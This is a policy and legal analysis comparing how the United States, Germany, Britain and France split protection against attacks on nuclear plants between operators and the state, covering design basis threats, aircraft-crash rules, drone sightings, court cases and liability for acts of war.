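After Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident, a National Academies committee looked for lessons for American plants. *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, a chapter of the committee's report, compares how the industry handles extreme accidents and extreme attacks. Companies routinely study accidents more severe than their plants were designed for and plan how to manage the consequences. The committee observed that there was no equivalent process for attacks beyond the design basis threat (DBT), but it did not make this a formal finding because it had no time for detailed briefings on the government's plans.

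The division of labor is also vague. The chapter assigns protection against these larger attacks to federal, state and local agencies, but a little later describes the plant's own guards as managing them, with help from the local police and "possibly" from other government agencies. In practice, then, the operator's guards would be the first to face an attack that the operator is excused from stopping.

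Attackers might also avoid the guards. The committee pointed out that they could damage substations, pipes or communication lines outside the plant at little risk. Lyman likewise warned in a 2010 article that American plants depend too heavily on outside electricity, which their staff cannot protect. Cutting the power lines would remove one layer of safety, but it would not by itself cause a meltdown, because plants have emergency power.

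Two commenters on the 2007 rule had raised a more basic objection, that traffic and poor communications in a large city could keep outside help from arriving in time. The NRC disagreed and pointed to the comprehensive reviews, but it also said the abilities of outside responders were beyond the scope of the rule. That exclusion is hard to defend, because the NRC had acknowledged that it set the DBT on assumptions about what those responders would contribute. If they would arrive too late, the operator's share of the defense may be too small.

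A 2003 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to work with the NRC to ensure that reactors were protected. According to Lyman, however, the department can only make recommendations, which the NRC is free to ignore. He thought the government had taken only "baby steps" toward defending plants against larger attacks and had not identified who would pay.

Lyman's example was the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In August 2003 the department offered to pay for a floating barrier to protect the plant's water intake, but the owner, Dominion, turned it down. Lyman presumed that Dominion did not want to pay for the barrier's upkeep. The company told the magazine that the barrier would have had "minimal impact" on security. Dominion may have been right, but the department had no power to require the barrier. The NRC had that power but did not intervene, because its existing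 rules did not require one.

Coordination may now become harder. Lyman reports that the NRC recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. According to the Congressional Research Service, that office handled emergency planning and the agency's work with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Other staff could take over these tasks. The NRC's mock attacks can't show whether coordination has suffered, because they don't simulate anything beyond the DBT.

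### Building a plant that survives

A plant that can withstand a crash does not depend on a fighter arriving in time. In June 2009 the NRC published a rule, 10 CFR 50.150, that required this of new reactors. The applicant had to analyze what would happen if a large commercial airliner hit its particular design, and then include whatever features were needed to pass two tests:

- The reactor core stays cooled, or the containment around it stays intact.
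- The spent fuel stays cooled, or the pool that holds it stays intact.

The applicant had to show this "with reduced use of operator actions", so that survival would not depend on a long series of correct decisions by people in a burning plant. It could use realistic calculations rather than assume the worst at every step. Because of the word "or", a design passes the first test even if the core melts, provided that the containment holds.

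The analysis led to changes in at least two designs. Lyman reported that the airliner would not break through the containment of GE-Hitachi's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, but would pierce the control building and the building around the containment, which housed a backup cooling system. The designers added a separate water supply for use if all the others failed. Westinghouse changed the shield building of its AP1000 reactor to resist an aircraft better, and the NRC demanded modifications and tests before it would accept the new structure. Engineers can fix such weaknesses much more easily on a drawing than in a finished plant.

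The NRC classed the new rule as an extra margin of safety because it had already decided that plants were adequately protected against aircraft. The agency's first proposal, in 2007, would have exempted new reactors built to designs it had already certified, but the commissioners voted three to one to extend the rule to those reactors.

This classification let the NRC apply the requirement to new reactors alone. If surviving a crash had been part of adequate protection rather than an extra margin, the agency would have had to require it of every existing plant without considering the cost. For existing plants, the NRC judged the emergency cooling plans it had ordered after 2001 sufficient.

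Asking more of a new building than of an old one is reasonable when the improvement is optional and rebuilding is expensive. But an airliner would do the same damage to a plant regardless of when it was licensed, so the distinction depends on the NRC being right that emergency measures at the older plants would work.

The rule also reopened a question that the AEC had closed in Paul Siegel's case in 1967, whether a reactor's design should account for an attack from the air. In 2009 the AEC's successor, the NRC, told designers to prepare for a deliberate aircraft crash. The enemy-of-the-state rule did not prevent this, because terrorists with no government behind them had shown they could hijack airliners. Applicants still did not have to design against a foreign air force's bombs, though a stronger building might give some protection against those too.

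A plant's strong construction protects it only against the kind of blow its designers had in mind. It does little against soldiers who want to take over the plant, as Russia's army did at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine in 2022.

### Drones

Drones are hard to place in the American division of responsibility because armies use them but hobbyists can buy them too. Like a truck bombing, which the NRC added to the DBT in 1994, an attack with a small drone needs no help from a foreign government. Yet the NRC has never required operators to defend against drones, as Lyman noted in September 2026.

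One reason is that guards have no legal authority to "interdict or shoot down" aircraft over their plants, including drones, as the NRC's fact sheet *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (January 2025) explains. Operators must instead report the flights. The fact sheet also states that plants can withstand hurricanes and earthquakes, and that the industry has worked with the FAA and the Department of Energy since late 2019 to restrict flights over certain plants.

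The other reason is technical. An earlier version of the NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* describes a classified study by Sandia National Laboratory, a government research center, whose public summary was released in October 2019. According to the NRC's account, quoted in the trade publication DRONELIFE, Sandia found no significant weakness that attackers could exploit with commercially available drones to cause radiological sabotage or steal nuclear material. Drones could photograph a plant's defenses, but the DBT already assumes that attackers know a lot about those defenses.

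The finding is reassuring about a drone acting alone, but less so about one that helps a team on the ground. It also covers only "commercially available" drones, which leaves out the more powerful ones a government could supply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* argues that drones have given terrorists new ways to defeat a plant's security, and that operators should have to update their plans. In a presentation responding to such worries, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported no known specific, credible drone threat to American plants and promised continual reassessment as drones improve.

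In *NRC Records*, Moltzen (2026) summarized a log of drone sightings at nuclear plants that the NRC released in October 2026. Operators filed 67 reports from 28 sites in 17 states between February 2024 and March 2026. At River Bend in Louisiana, guards saw about five drones some 100 feet above the reactor building. None of the reports identifies who was flying the drones, and the NRC closed every one as unresolved.

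Some of these sightings may have been mistakes. Most happened after dark, and almost half fell within eight weeks in the winter of 2024–25, when drone sightings were national news and guards may have been watching the sky more closely. But during a series of sightings at the Surry plant in Virginia, the control tower at a nearby military base confirmed a drone on its radar.

The log also gives a rare view of what happens when an operator passes a problem to the authorities. Several entries in the NRC's record are discouraging:

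- In September 2025, staff at the Braidwood plant in Illinois saw two drones over the site and tried to call the FAA. Nobody answered.
- In February 2026, a worker at Three Mile Island reported a drone that stayed for four or five minutes. The state police heard about it almost two hours later and found nothing.
- In March 2026, drones flew around the Byron plant in Illinois, on and off, for more than two hours. Local police came and saw two of them, but the entry mentions no attempt to bring them down.

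Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and an FAA official could not have stopped the drones at Braidwood by answering the phone. The agencies might respond much faster to an obvious attack. But a drone can cross a plant in seconds, and operators have up to four hours to report suspicious flights. This reporting system can help investigators find a pattern, though it can't protect the plant from a drone that is already there.

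Foreign governments may be behind some drone flights elsewhere. Hooper (2026) reports in *Mysterious drones spotted flying over nuclear power plant* that at least seven drones approached the Gösgen plant in Switzerland in July, despite a no-fly zone. The plant's spokesman called the threat "negligible", and it was unclear who had sent them. The article also cites a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, which linked ships in Russia's "shadow fleet" to drone flights over European airports, bases and nuclear sites. If that is right, a drone over a reactor may be a teenager's toy or part of a foreign intelligence operation.

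Pressure for stronger defenses extends well beyond nuclear plants. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* (2026) argued in June that security for the soccer World Cup showed the need for wider protection. Letting nuclear guards disable drones would be risky because a damaged drone can fall on people or equipment, and jamming its radio signal can disrupt other devices. Letting them do so would also weaken the NRC's reason for leaving drones out of the DBT. Guards can't acquire air defense missiles, but the equipment needed to stop a small drone is far more modest, and the main barrier is legal.

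Some protection needs no change in the law. An operator can put netting or a roof over exposed equipment without interfering with any aircraft, just as it can put a barrier in front of a truck. The NRC could require this where it would help, even though guards lack the authority to shoot at drones. An argument against requiring it would have to rely on Sandia's finding that commercial drones can't cause a dangerous release, and the public summary of that study is now seven years old.

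## How do other countries divide the duty?

Germany, Britain and France also make nuclear operators responsible for attacks up to some limit and the state responsible for larger ones. None of the three has an express exemption like section 50.13 for attacks by enemies of the state. Britain and France post armed police or gendarmes at their power plants and charge the operators for them, while the United States has refused to use federal guards. Germany leaves on-site security mainly to the operator, but its courts have let neighbors sue over whether a nuclear facility could survive a deliberate airliner crash.

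### The IAEA's recommendations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes recommendations on protecting nuclear plants and materials, mainly in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, which dates from 2011. The document does not bind states by itself, but NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, observes that governments treat it as more authoritative than the agency's other security guides. Some governments have written it into national regulations or agreements with other countries. The IAEA has begun to revise it, and NTI (2026) argues that the new version should reflect threats that are changing quickly because of technology.

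Under these recommendations, the state defines the threat and the operator builds protection against it. The operator must also prepare contingency plans that, according to a summary by Hiroshima for Peace, take into account what the response forces will do. A separate IAEA guide, Nuclear Security Series 10-G (Revision 1), explains how to write a design basis threat (DBT) and what to do about threats that exceed it.

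The IAEA advises each state to set a level of attacker capability above which the state, rather than the operator, is mainly responsible for the response. The DBT should describe only attackers below that level, because an operator may lack the means to deal with stronger ones. The operator may still have to help the state stop those stronger attackers or limit the damage. This is close to the NRC's 2007 position, because the boundary depends on what the attackers can do. A state may label attackers "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but it should define them by attributes such as numbers, weapons and skills.

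The guide's method begins with a national assessment of every credible threat. Officials remove attackers who could not cause serious harm or have no wish to, then combine the rest into realistic types. They adjust these for policy reasons and for the features of particular sites. Two of the guide's warnings bear on attacks by foreign governments:

- Officials should be cautious about leaving out a highly capable attacker only because it seems to lack a motive.
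- They should not leave out an attacker because existing defenses would stop it, since an operator might later remove defenses that the DBT no longer required.

A state that followed the first warning could not dismiss a foreign intelligence service as a threat just because relations were good that year. It could still decide that the service's capabilities were above the threshold, which would make defending against it the government's responsibility.

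The IAEA also lets states consider cost when they set the threshold and adjust the DBT. American law doesn't let the NRC consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. The IAEA's approach is more candid because a government can explain how cost affected its decision, whereas the NRC has had to defend its limit without mentioning money. But the IAEA's approach also makes it easier for a government to choose a weak DBT because a strong one would be expensive.

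For new plants, the guide suggests designing against a stronger threat than current intelligence indicates, because later upgrades may cost more. Paul Siegel had similarly asked the AEC to consider future threats to Turkey Point.

### Armed forces and the physical protection treaty

Unlike the IAEA's recommendations, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a binding treaty. The original 1980 version dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 extended it to protecting nuclear facilities against sabotage. Each member state is wholly responsible for its own system of protection, but should ensure that license holders have the prime responsibility for putting it into practice.

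The amended Article 2 excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, which the law of war governs. It also excludes the official activities of a state's military forces, to the extent that other rules of international law govern those activities.

This exclusion resembles section 50.13, but it determines which law applies to soldiers who attack a plant and does not address what the plant's owner must build. The treaty therefore allows a government to require a roof that would withstand a bomb. The amendment also states that nothing in it authorizes the use of force against peaceful nuclear facilities.

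The exclusion is also narrower than the American rule. If a civilian intelligence officer sabotages a reactor in peacetime, the treaty would normally still apply, because the officer does not belong to armed forces in an armed conflict. Section 50.13, read literally, excuses an applicant from providing measures specifically to protect against such sabotage.

### Third parties in German law

To get a license under Germany's Atomic Energy Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Atomgesetz*, 1959), an applicant must ensure "the required protection" against disruptive acts or other interference by third parties. The same wording applies to power plants and to the storage and transport of spent fuel. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, so the condition now matters mostly for storage sites and plants being dismantled.

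The term "third parties" is not limited by nationality or allegiance. In 1989 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, decided that protection against them must meet the same standard as protection against accidents. The applicant and the authorities must use the current state of science and technology to ensure that harm is "practically excluded". The public has to accept only the small "residual risk" that nobody can reduce further.

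After September 11, 2001, the main dispute was whether a deliberate airliner crash counted as part of the residual risk. If it did, the license holder did not have to prepare for it and neighbors could not complain.

### The Brunsbüttel case

In November 2003 Germany's federal radiation protection office licensed a storage building beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant, northwest of Hamburg. The license allowed the operator to store spent fuel there for 40 years in up to 80 Castor casks. A man who lived about six kilometers away sued, arguing that the license did not ensure enough protection against an airliner flown into the building or armor-piercing weapons fired at the casks.

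The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed his suit in 2007. It agreed that the operator had to guard against terrorists "until the police arrive", but held that this duty protected only the public as a whole. The court reasoned that terrorists aim at the state and the population, so a person who lives nearby has no individual right to protection from them.

The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) reversed this decision in April 2008. It held that a neighbor's right depends on whom the radiation could reach, and that the attackers' motives are irrelevant (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). A danger to one person does not become smaller because it also threatens many others. The need for secrecy may restrict what a court can examine, but it does not justify refusing to hear the case.

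The court also considered an argument similar to section 50.13. Some German courts and scholars held that the Act did not cover acts of war, and that it did not cover terrorist attacks because they were so similar to war in kind and severity. The judges did not decide whether the Act excludes war. They ruled that terrorism was different enough from war in any case, and that it would be strange to exclude especially serious attacks from a law written to protect people from nuclear dangers.

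The German court accepted that fighting terrorism is primarily the state's job. But it said the operator must still provide the best protection within its own area of responsibility, because the operator runs the facility that makes a catastrophic attack possible. The court saw the two duties as complementary, whereas the AEC had treated defense against enemies as the military's job.

Under the ruling, neighbors have to describe a sequence of events that reveals a gap in the protection, is too likely to count as residual risk, and could do them serious harm. They cannot demand a particular security measure. The licensing authority decides how much protection is needed, and a court may check only whether the authority had enough information and took account of current science and technology. The judges sent the case back to Schleswig with those instructions.

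In a separate case in March 2012, the Federal Administrative Court decided that a deliberate airliner crash was not part of the residual risk, so the authorities had to consider it when they licensed a facility. In June 2013 the OVG Schleswig (2013), the regional court that had first dismissed the neighbor's suit, annulled the Brunsbüttel license. It found that the radiation protection office had not adequately investigated or assessed the dangers, including a crash by an Airbus A380, the largest airliner, and an attack with newer armor-piercing weapons. The Federal Administrative Court let the annulment stand in January 2015, according to *Das Aus für die Zwischenlager ist auch das Aus für die AKW* (2015) in the antinuclear newsletter Strahlentelex.

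The annulment established only that the authority had not done enough to rule out the harm, not that an airliner would break open the casks. The spent fuel had no other licensed place to go, and the state government ordered the operator to keep it in the building. The operator applied for a new license that would include structural improvements to security. The neighbor had won after almost ten years, but the main result was that the operator and the authorities had to do the work again.

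Unlike the Ninth Circuit in 2009, German judges did not make the result depend on what guards can do. They considered structural and technical measures first and treated organizational ones as a supplement.

### The German amendment of 2021

The German government (Bundesregierung) thought the courts had gone too far when judges began to substitute their own technical opinions for secret information about expected attacks, which licensing authorities cannot reveal in open court. In its *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, a bill to amend the Atomic Energy Act, the government warned that Germany might even break its promise to take back waste from foreign reprocessing plants because it could not defend the storage licenses.

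The amendment describes security as an "integrated" system of measures by the license holder and the state. Its most important provision, section 44, lets the authorities determine which attacks a license holder must plan for. A site has the required protection if the authorities judge that the measures in its license are enough against those attacks.

The assumed attacks, or *Lastannahmen* (literally "load assumptions"), are the German equivalent of the DBT. The federal ministry responsible for nuclear safety sets them together with police and security officials, and the domestic and foreign intelligence services take part. License holders can comment. The details are classified, and officials normally review the assumptions at least every three years. The government explained that license holders generally need not take any measures against attacks beyond the assumptions.

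It explains more carefully than the AEC did in 1967 why an operator should bear any of the burden. The operator does not cause terrorism, which arises from politics and crime, and cannot influence how likely an attack is. But by running a nuclear facility, it gives attackers something they can misuse, and it is responsible for that added danger. This reasoning applies equally to a foreign government's saboteurs. It supports a duty to keep the danger small and leaves pursuing the attackers to the state.

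Section 44 also sets a radiation guideline for choosing security measures. After an assumed attack, a person should receive no more than about 100 millisieverts, counting seven days of external exposure and the dose from inhaled material up to the age of 70. The NRC's pending proposal has a limit of 25 rem, or 250 millisieverts, but the two figures measure different things, so the German guideline is not simply two and a half times as strict. Under both approaches, a defense can succeed even if some radioactive material is released.

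The bill was controversial because it affected what neighbors could achieve in court. Wollenteit, a lawyer who wrote an opinion on the draft for the environmental group BUND, called it an attempt to roll back the case law and make an already difficult kind of lawsuit harder. BUND (2020) suggested that the bill might be the environment ministry's response to the Brunsbüttel annulment. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats supported it in committee, as did the far-right AfD, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2021). Parliament passed it on June 10, 2021, with minor changes set out in the Bundestag's *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021).

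The German government faced a real problem, because an authority with good classified reasons could lose a case when it could not state them. German procedure provides for a separate ruling on whether officials may withhold files, but that doesn't allow them to rely on the secrets to win the main case. Yet the courts had already promised to limit their review, and an inadequate investigation, the reason the Brunsbüttel license failed, is exactly the kind of flaw that judges should still catch under that limited review. They could no longer do so if they treated the authority's own assessment as conclusive.

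### German lawsuits since the amendment

Neighbors can still sue, but a more recent case shows how hard it is to win. Five people who owned land between 4 and 11 kilometers from the Gundremmingen storage site in Bavaria wanted the authorities to revoke its license. They cited the risk of an A380 crash, attacks with hand-carried armor-piercing weapons, and the deliberate crash of an armed military aircraft whose bombs might destroy some of the casks. The building's concrete walls are about 85 centimeters thick, but the storage concept relies mainly on the casks for protection.

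Bavaria's higher administrative court dismissed the case in April 2024. In its judgment, *Verpflichtungsklage auf Rücknahme/Widerruf einer atomrechtlichen Aufbewahrungsgenehmigung für Kernbrennstoffe* (VGH München, 2024), the court held that the executive is primarily responsible for deciding which attacks to assume. If the authority has investigated sufficiently and used the results, judges may review only whether its conclusion was arbitrary.

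The new statute may not have decided the outcome, because the court also relied on principles from earlier case law. The neighbors also got more than an American litigant probably would have. The authorities gave them redacted studies of what an A380 or another airliner would do to the site. In 2014, before the lawsuit began, the authorities had also approved extra concrete walls and new doors to protect the casks from attackers at close range.

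The duty to consider a crash also has limits. In its *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021), available in English, the Federal Administrative Court of Germany ruled on the dismantling of the Isar 1 reactor in Bavaria. It allowed the authorities to treat an airliner crash on new storage areas for less radioactive waste as residual risk. These areas held little that could cause serious harm and would have little symbolic value for terrorists. The court distinguished them from reactors containing fuel and from spent fuel stores, where the 2012 ruling still applied.

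### Armed police at British plants

In Britain, private security companies cannot normally arm their staff, so a reasonable-expectation standard like the NRC's would require very little of a private guard force. The state instead supplies armed officers through the Civil Nuclear Constabulary. Parliament created the constabulary in the Energy Act 2004, and in April 2005 it replaced an earlier force that belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Its main job is to protect civil nuclear sites and nuclear material, including material in transit. Its officers have police powers on those sites and within five kilometers of them.

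The operators pay for the constabulary, but a chief constable directs the officers, under the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, whose members the government appoints. An operator has a strong interest in keeping the bill down, but it cannot cut the number of officers on its own.

The operator keeps other security duties. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, it must have and follow a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, an independent agency that also inspects the site. The government supplies the classified DBT, and the operator must show how fences, access controls, computer security and the armed officers together meet the required standard.

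Under this arrangement, the operator can pay for a public force, which addresses one of the NRC's objections to federal guards, their cost to the government. Command is still divided because the plant's managers and the police work for different organizations, though they can rehearse joint decisions.

A government may also need a state force's officers elsewhere. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, soldiers took over some duties at civil nuclear sites so that the constabulary's armed officers could reinforce police in other places. The sites kept an armed guard, and Britain showed that it could bring in the military quickly. But the government was moving specialist officers away from the plants when it thought another attack might be imminent.

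Operators rely on other police forces and the armed services against attacks too large for the constabulary. British rules also prohibit most flights close to nuclear sites, a restriction the NRC refused to request around American plants. A citizen can ask the courts to review a regulator's decision, and British judges can sometimes consider secret evidence in closed hearings. Such hearings would partly solve the problem that led Germany to change its law, but the citizen would not see the evidence, and British judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

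### Gendarmes at French plants

Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all of France's nuclear power plants, has been fully state-owned since 2023. Dividing the duty between operator and state therefore partly means dividing it between two public bodies, though EDF has its own budget and legal duties.

Each French nuclear power plant has a specialized protection platoon of the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The gendarmes began to take up these posts in 2009 under an agreement with the plants' operator, EDF, which pays for them. They remain under the Gendarmerie's command and train with its elite intervention unit, the GIGN, which can reinforce them. EDF provides the barriers, alarms and access controls, and its own security staff work alongside the platoon. Some other nuclear sites, such as France's atomic research centers, have relied on their own armed security teams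 instead.

France's Defense Code has long required operators of vitally important installations to help protect them, at their own expense, against "any threat", especially terrorism. It describes these installations partly by how much their loss would reduce the country's "war potential". The AEC had cited other vital industries in the United States as a reason to ask nothing special of reactors. French law does nearly the opposite, giving the operator of any vital installation a special duty because the country might need the installation in a war.

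In France, ministers use classified directives to set the threats that operators must prepare for, so "any threat" does not mean that an operator must defeat any attacker. The operator submits a protection plan for approval. The prefect, who represents the central government in each department, coordinates the public forces in a larger emergency. The air force polices French airspace, including the restricted zones around nuclear plants.

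In October 2017, Greenpeace activists tested parts of this system when they broke into the grounds of the Cattenom plant, near the border with Luxembourg, and set off fireworks close to a building that held spent fuel. EDF emphasized that gendarmes had stopped them before they reached the nuclear area. Greenpeace answered that they had got close enough to show that the fuel was vulnerable. The intrusion suggests that an armed state force cannot compensate for a building that is exposed to attack from outside the inner fence. It is weak evidence of how the gendarmes would deal with armed attackers, because they recognized the intruders as protesters and had good reason not to shoot.

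State guards have not solved the drone problem either. In autumn 2014, unidentified drones flew over more than a dozen French nuclear sites, and investigators never explained most of the flights.

### The limits compared

The table compares power plants and, for Germany, the remaining spent fuel stores.

| Country | Who sets the threat? | Who guards the site? | Who answers above the threat? | Can a citizen challenge the limit in court? |
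|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The NRC | The operator's private guards | Police, federal agencies and the armed forces | Yes, through a challenge to the DBT rule, but judges defer to the NRC and the details are secret |
| Germany | Federal and state authorities | The operator's security service, until the police arrive | Police and other public authorities | Yes. Neighbors can challenge a license, but review is limited |
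| Britain | The government | An armed state police force, paid for by operators | Other police forces and the armed services | In principle, by judicial review |
| France | Government ministers | Gendarmes paid for by EDF, with EDF's own security staff | The prefect, the Gendarmerie's special units and the armed forces | In principle, before the administrative courts |

In all four countries, the authorities define in secret the threat that operators must guard against, and the state takes over when an attack is too large for the operator. The most important differences concern the guards and the courts. British and French plants have guards with public powers and close links to the forces that would reinforce them, so responsibility passes less abruptly from the operator to the state. Germany has given neighbors the clearest route into court, although cases there have become harder to win.

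Of the four countries, only the United States has an express clause like section 50.13. Countries outside the four may have one, but neither the IAEA's guidance nor the amended treaty requires it. A threshold based on capability already excuses an operator from having to defeat an air force. A separate exemption for enemies makes a difference only in decisions about a building's design or below the threshold, where it could excuse an operator from stopping saboteurs its guards could handle.

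The Gundremmingen neighbors raised the deliberate crash of an armed military jet, a scenario that shows how the clause could affect a building's design. A German authority can reject the scenario as too unlikely only if it has a defensible assessment. If an enemy's pilot were flying the jet, an American applicant could cite section 50.13 without discussing the likelihood.

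## Who pays for the damage if an enemy attacks?

Section 50.13 would excuse that applicant from designing its plant to withstand the jet. Nuclear liability law separately determines who compensates the neighbors if the jet hits. In the United States, the system that pays for reactor accidents excludes an "act of war", and the main international conventions free the operator from liability for damage due to armed conflict. The same systems generally cover damage by terrorists. A cyber attack that a government denies is hard to classify as war or terrorism, unlike a missile attack.

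### Not defending and not paying

A government could require an operator to build a bombproof roof and still use taxes to compensate the neighbors if the roof failed, or it could excuse the operator from building the roof but make it pay for the damage. The D.C. Circuit distinguished between the duty to prevent damage and the duty to pay for it in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1968), when it rejected Siegel's argument from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear liability.

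The two excuses also apply to different events. Section 50.13 depends on whether the attacker is an "enemy", while the Price-Anderson exclusion depends on whether the attack is an "act of war". If a foreign agent sabotages a reactor in peacetime, the operator might have to pay for the damage even if it had no duty to take measures specifically against the agent.

### How nuclear liability normally works

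In an ordinary lawsuit, people harmed by a company usually have to prove that it was careless. Nuclear liability laws generally make the operator pay whether or not it was at fault, and require it to carry insurance. In return, most cap what it owes. Congress adopted such a system because companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. In 2024, it extended the government's authority to cover new reactors through 2065.

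The American version removes the question of fault indirectly. Operators agree in advance to waive most of their legal defenses if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release that has caused or will probably cause substantial damage offsite. Under the tests in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the damage is substantial if, for example, it totals $5 million or puts five people in the hospital within 30 days. No court can review the NRC's decision. The NRC declined to make this declaration for Three Mile Island.

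The owner of each large plant buys $500 million of liability insurance for the site. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to $158,026,000 per reactor, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (2026). They may also owe a 5 percent surcharge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counted 95 reactors in the pool in July 2025, which puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge and the site's own insurance.

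No American accident has come close to using it. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. But the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites media reports that damage to the public from the Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion.

### The war exclusions

The American exclusion is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which defines "public liability" as legal liability resulting from a nuclear incident, except for certain claims, including those "arising out of an act of war". Under the Act, operators must have insurance for public liability, the cap limits it, and Congress has committed itself to act if it exceeds the cap. None of these three provisions covers a claim that arises from an act of war. The Act does not define "act of war" or name anyone to decide whether one has occurred.

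The insurance policy may exclude more than the Act does. The NRC's model policy, which actual policies can depart from, excludes damage due to "war, whether or not declared, civil war, insurrection, rebellion or revolution", and any act "incident to" these. A domestic uprising could fit that list without being an act of war under the Act. The operator might then owe money under the Act that its insurer refused to pay. The policy for the reactor owners' shared layer could have the same gap, since American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes it as "following form", which normally means it adopts the terms of the policy beneath it.

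Many other countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Article 9 of the Paris Convention frees the operator from liability for damage "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, or insurrection". Article IV of the Vienna Convention lists the same four events, and its 1997 revision requires the operator to prove that one of them directly caused the damage. Neither article mentions terrorism, so lawyers generally conclude that the operator remains liable for damage from a terrorist attack unless the attack is part of one of the listed events.

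Both conventions originally also exempted operators from liability for damage caused by exceptionally grave natural disasters, unless national law provided otherwise. The revisions of 1997 and 2004 removed that exemption but kept the one for war. Governments evidently decided that operators should be liable even for natural disasters they could not prevent, but not for war.

The word "directly" could be hard to apply at a plant like Zaporizhzhia, since Ukraine belongs to the Vienna Convention. If shelling cut the plant's power lines and a badly maintained emergency generator then failed, the operator would blame the war, and the neighbors would dispute this by pointing to the generator. Treating Ukraine's state nuclear company as the responsible operator is also awkward while Russian soldiers control the plant.

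Germany does not apply the Paris exclusion to its own operators. Its Atomic Energy Act keeps them liable even for damage due to armed conflict, but caps that liability at €2.5 billion. The state guarantees compensation up to that amount. For damage from other causes, the operator's liability is unlimited. The German rule shows that a government can guarantee some compensation for war damage without exposing the operator to unlimited loss.

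### One release with three causes

Suppose a release from one large American reactor causes $20 billion of off-site damage, and the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The table shows who would pay if the cause was an accident, an attack by terrorists with no government behind them, or a missile fired by a foreign military. We assume that the missile strike counts as an act of war and that the reactor owners' policies follow the model exclusion.

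| Source of money | Accident | Terrorists | Foreign missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's liability insurance | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| Charges on the owners of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion | Nothing |
| The 5 percent surcharge | $750 million | $750 million | Nothing |
| Damage still unpaid | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |
| Congress's commitment under the Act | To take the action needed for full compensation | The same | None |

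Collecting the $15 billion for victims after an accident would take more than six years, because the rules limit the main charge to $24,714,000 per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion for the whole pool. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* sets aside no money for the last $3.7 billion, but it makes a strong political promise that Congress will "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly.

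Victims of a terrorist attack could claim from the same layers. According to a draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), the nuclear insurers' policies have no terrorism exclusions. The insurers can offer this coverage because the federal government reinsures them against terrorism, under a program that a 2019 law extended through 2027. If the program ended, the insurers would probably replace the separate limit for each site with one limit shared by the whole industry. An attack on several plants could then exhaust the first layer quickly.

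The missile's victims would have no claim on any of these layers, though their injuries and contaminated homes would be the same. Their own insurance would not help much either, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents and usually war.

### What the missile's victims could still claim

The president could declare a disaster and release federal aid under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. This aid is meant for urgent needs and would not replace a contaminated house. Officials would also have to improvise. In a 2015 exercise simulating an accident at a South Carolina plant, many participants remained confused about how Stafford aid worked with Price-Anderson compensation, even though no one had to decide whether a war had begun.

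Congress could create a special fund, and after an attack on American soil it would be under great pressure to do so. There are precedents. During the Second World War, the federal War Damage Corporation sold Americans insurance against enemy attack, and after September 11, 2001, Congress set up a fund to compensate the injured and the families of the dead. But victims' compensation would depend on what legislators chose to do in the middle of a war.

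Victims could also seek compensation from the foreign government. American courts generally cannot hear suits against foreign states, and the 2016 law that made it easier to sue them over terrorism in the United States excludes acts of war. Payment is more likely if the attacker loses. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council made Iraq pay victims $52.4 billion from its oil revenue, but the last payment came in 2022.

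The neighbors might also be able to sue the operator, because the American exclusion doesn't expressly free the operator from liability as the conventions do. The exclusion only removes war claims from "public liability", and the cap on damages applies only to public liability. So in principle the neighbors could bring an ordinary negligence suit with no cap, and the operator might have no insurance for it.

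Plaintiffs would probably lose. The waiver of defenses applies only within the Price-Anderson system, so outside it they would have to prove that the operator was negligent. The operator would answer that federal law expressly excused it from protecting the plant against an enemy's missile. The two excuses reinforce each other, because an operator with no duty to defend against an attack can more easily deny that it was negligent.

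### When is terrorism an act of war?

The table's middle column depends on treating terrorism as something other than war. In January 2002, Dan Guttman, a lawyer, told a Senate subcommittee that the Price-Anderson Act left this unclear. He urged Congress to consider stating whether the Act covered terrorism and who would decide (*Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, Guttman, 2002). Congress has since amended the Act's definitions, including in 2005 and 2024, without explaining the phrase "act of war".

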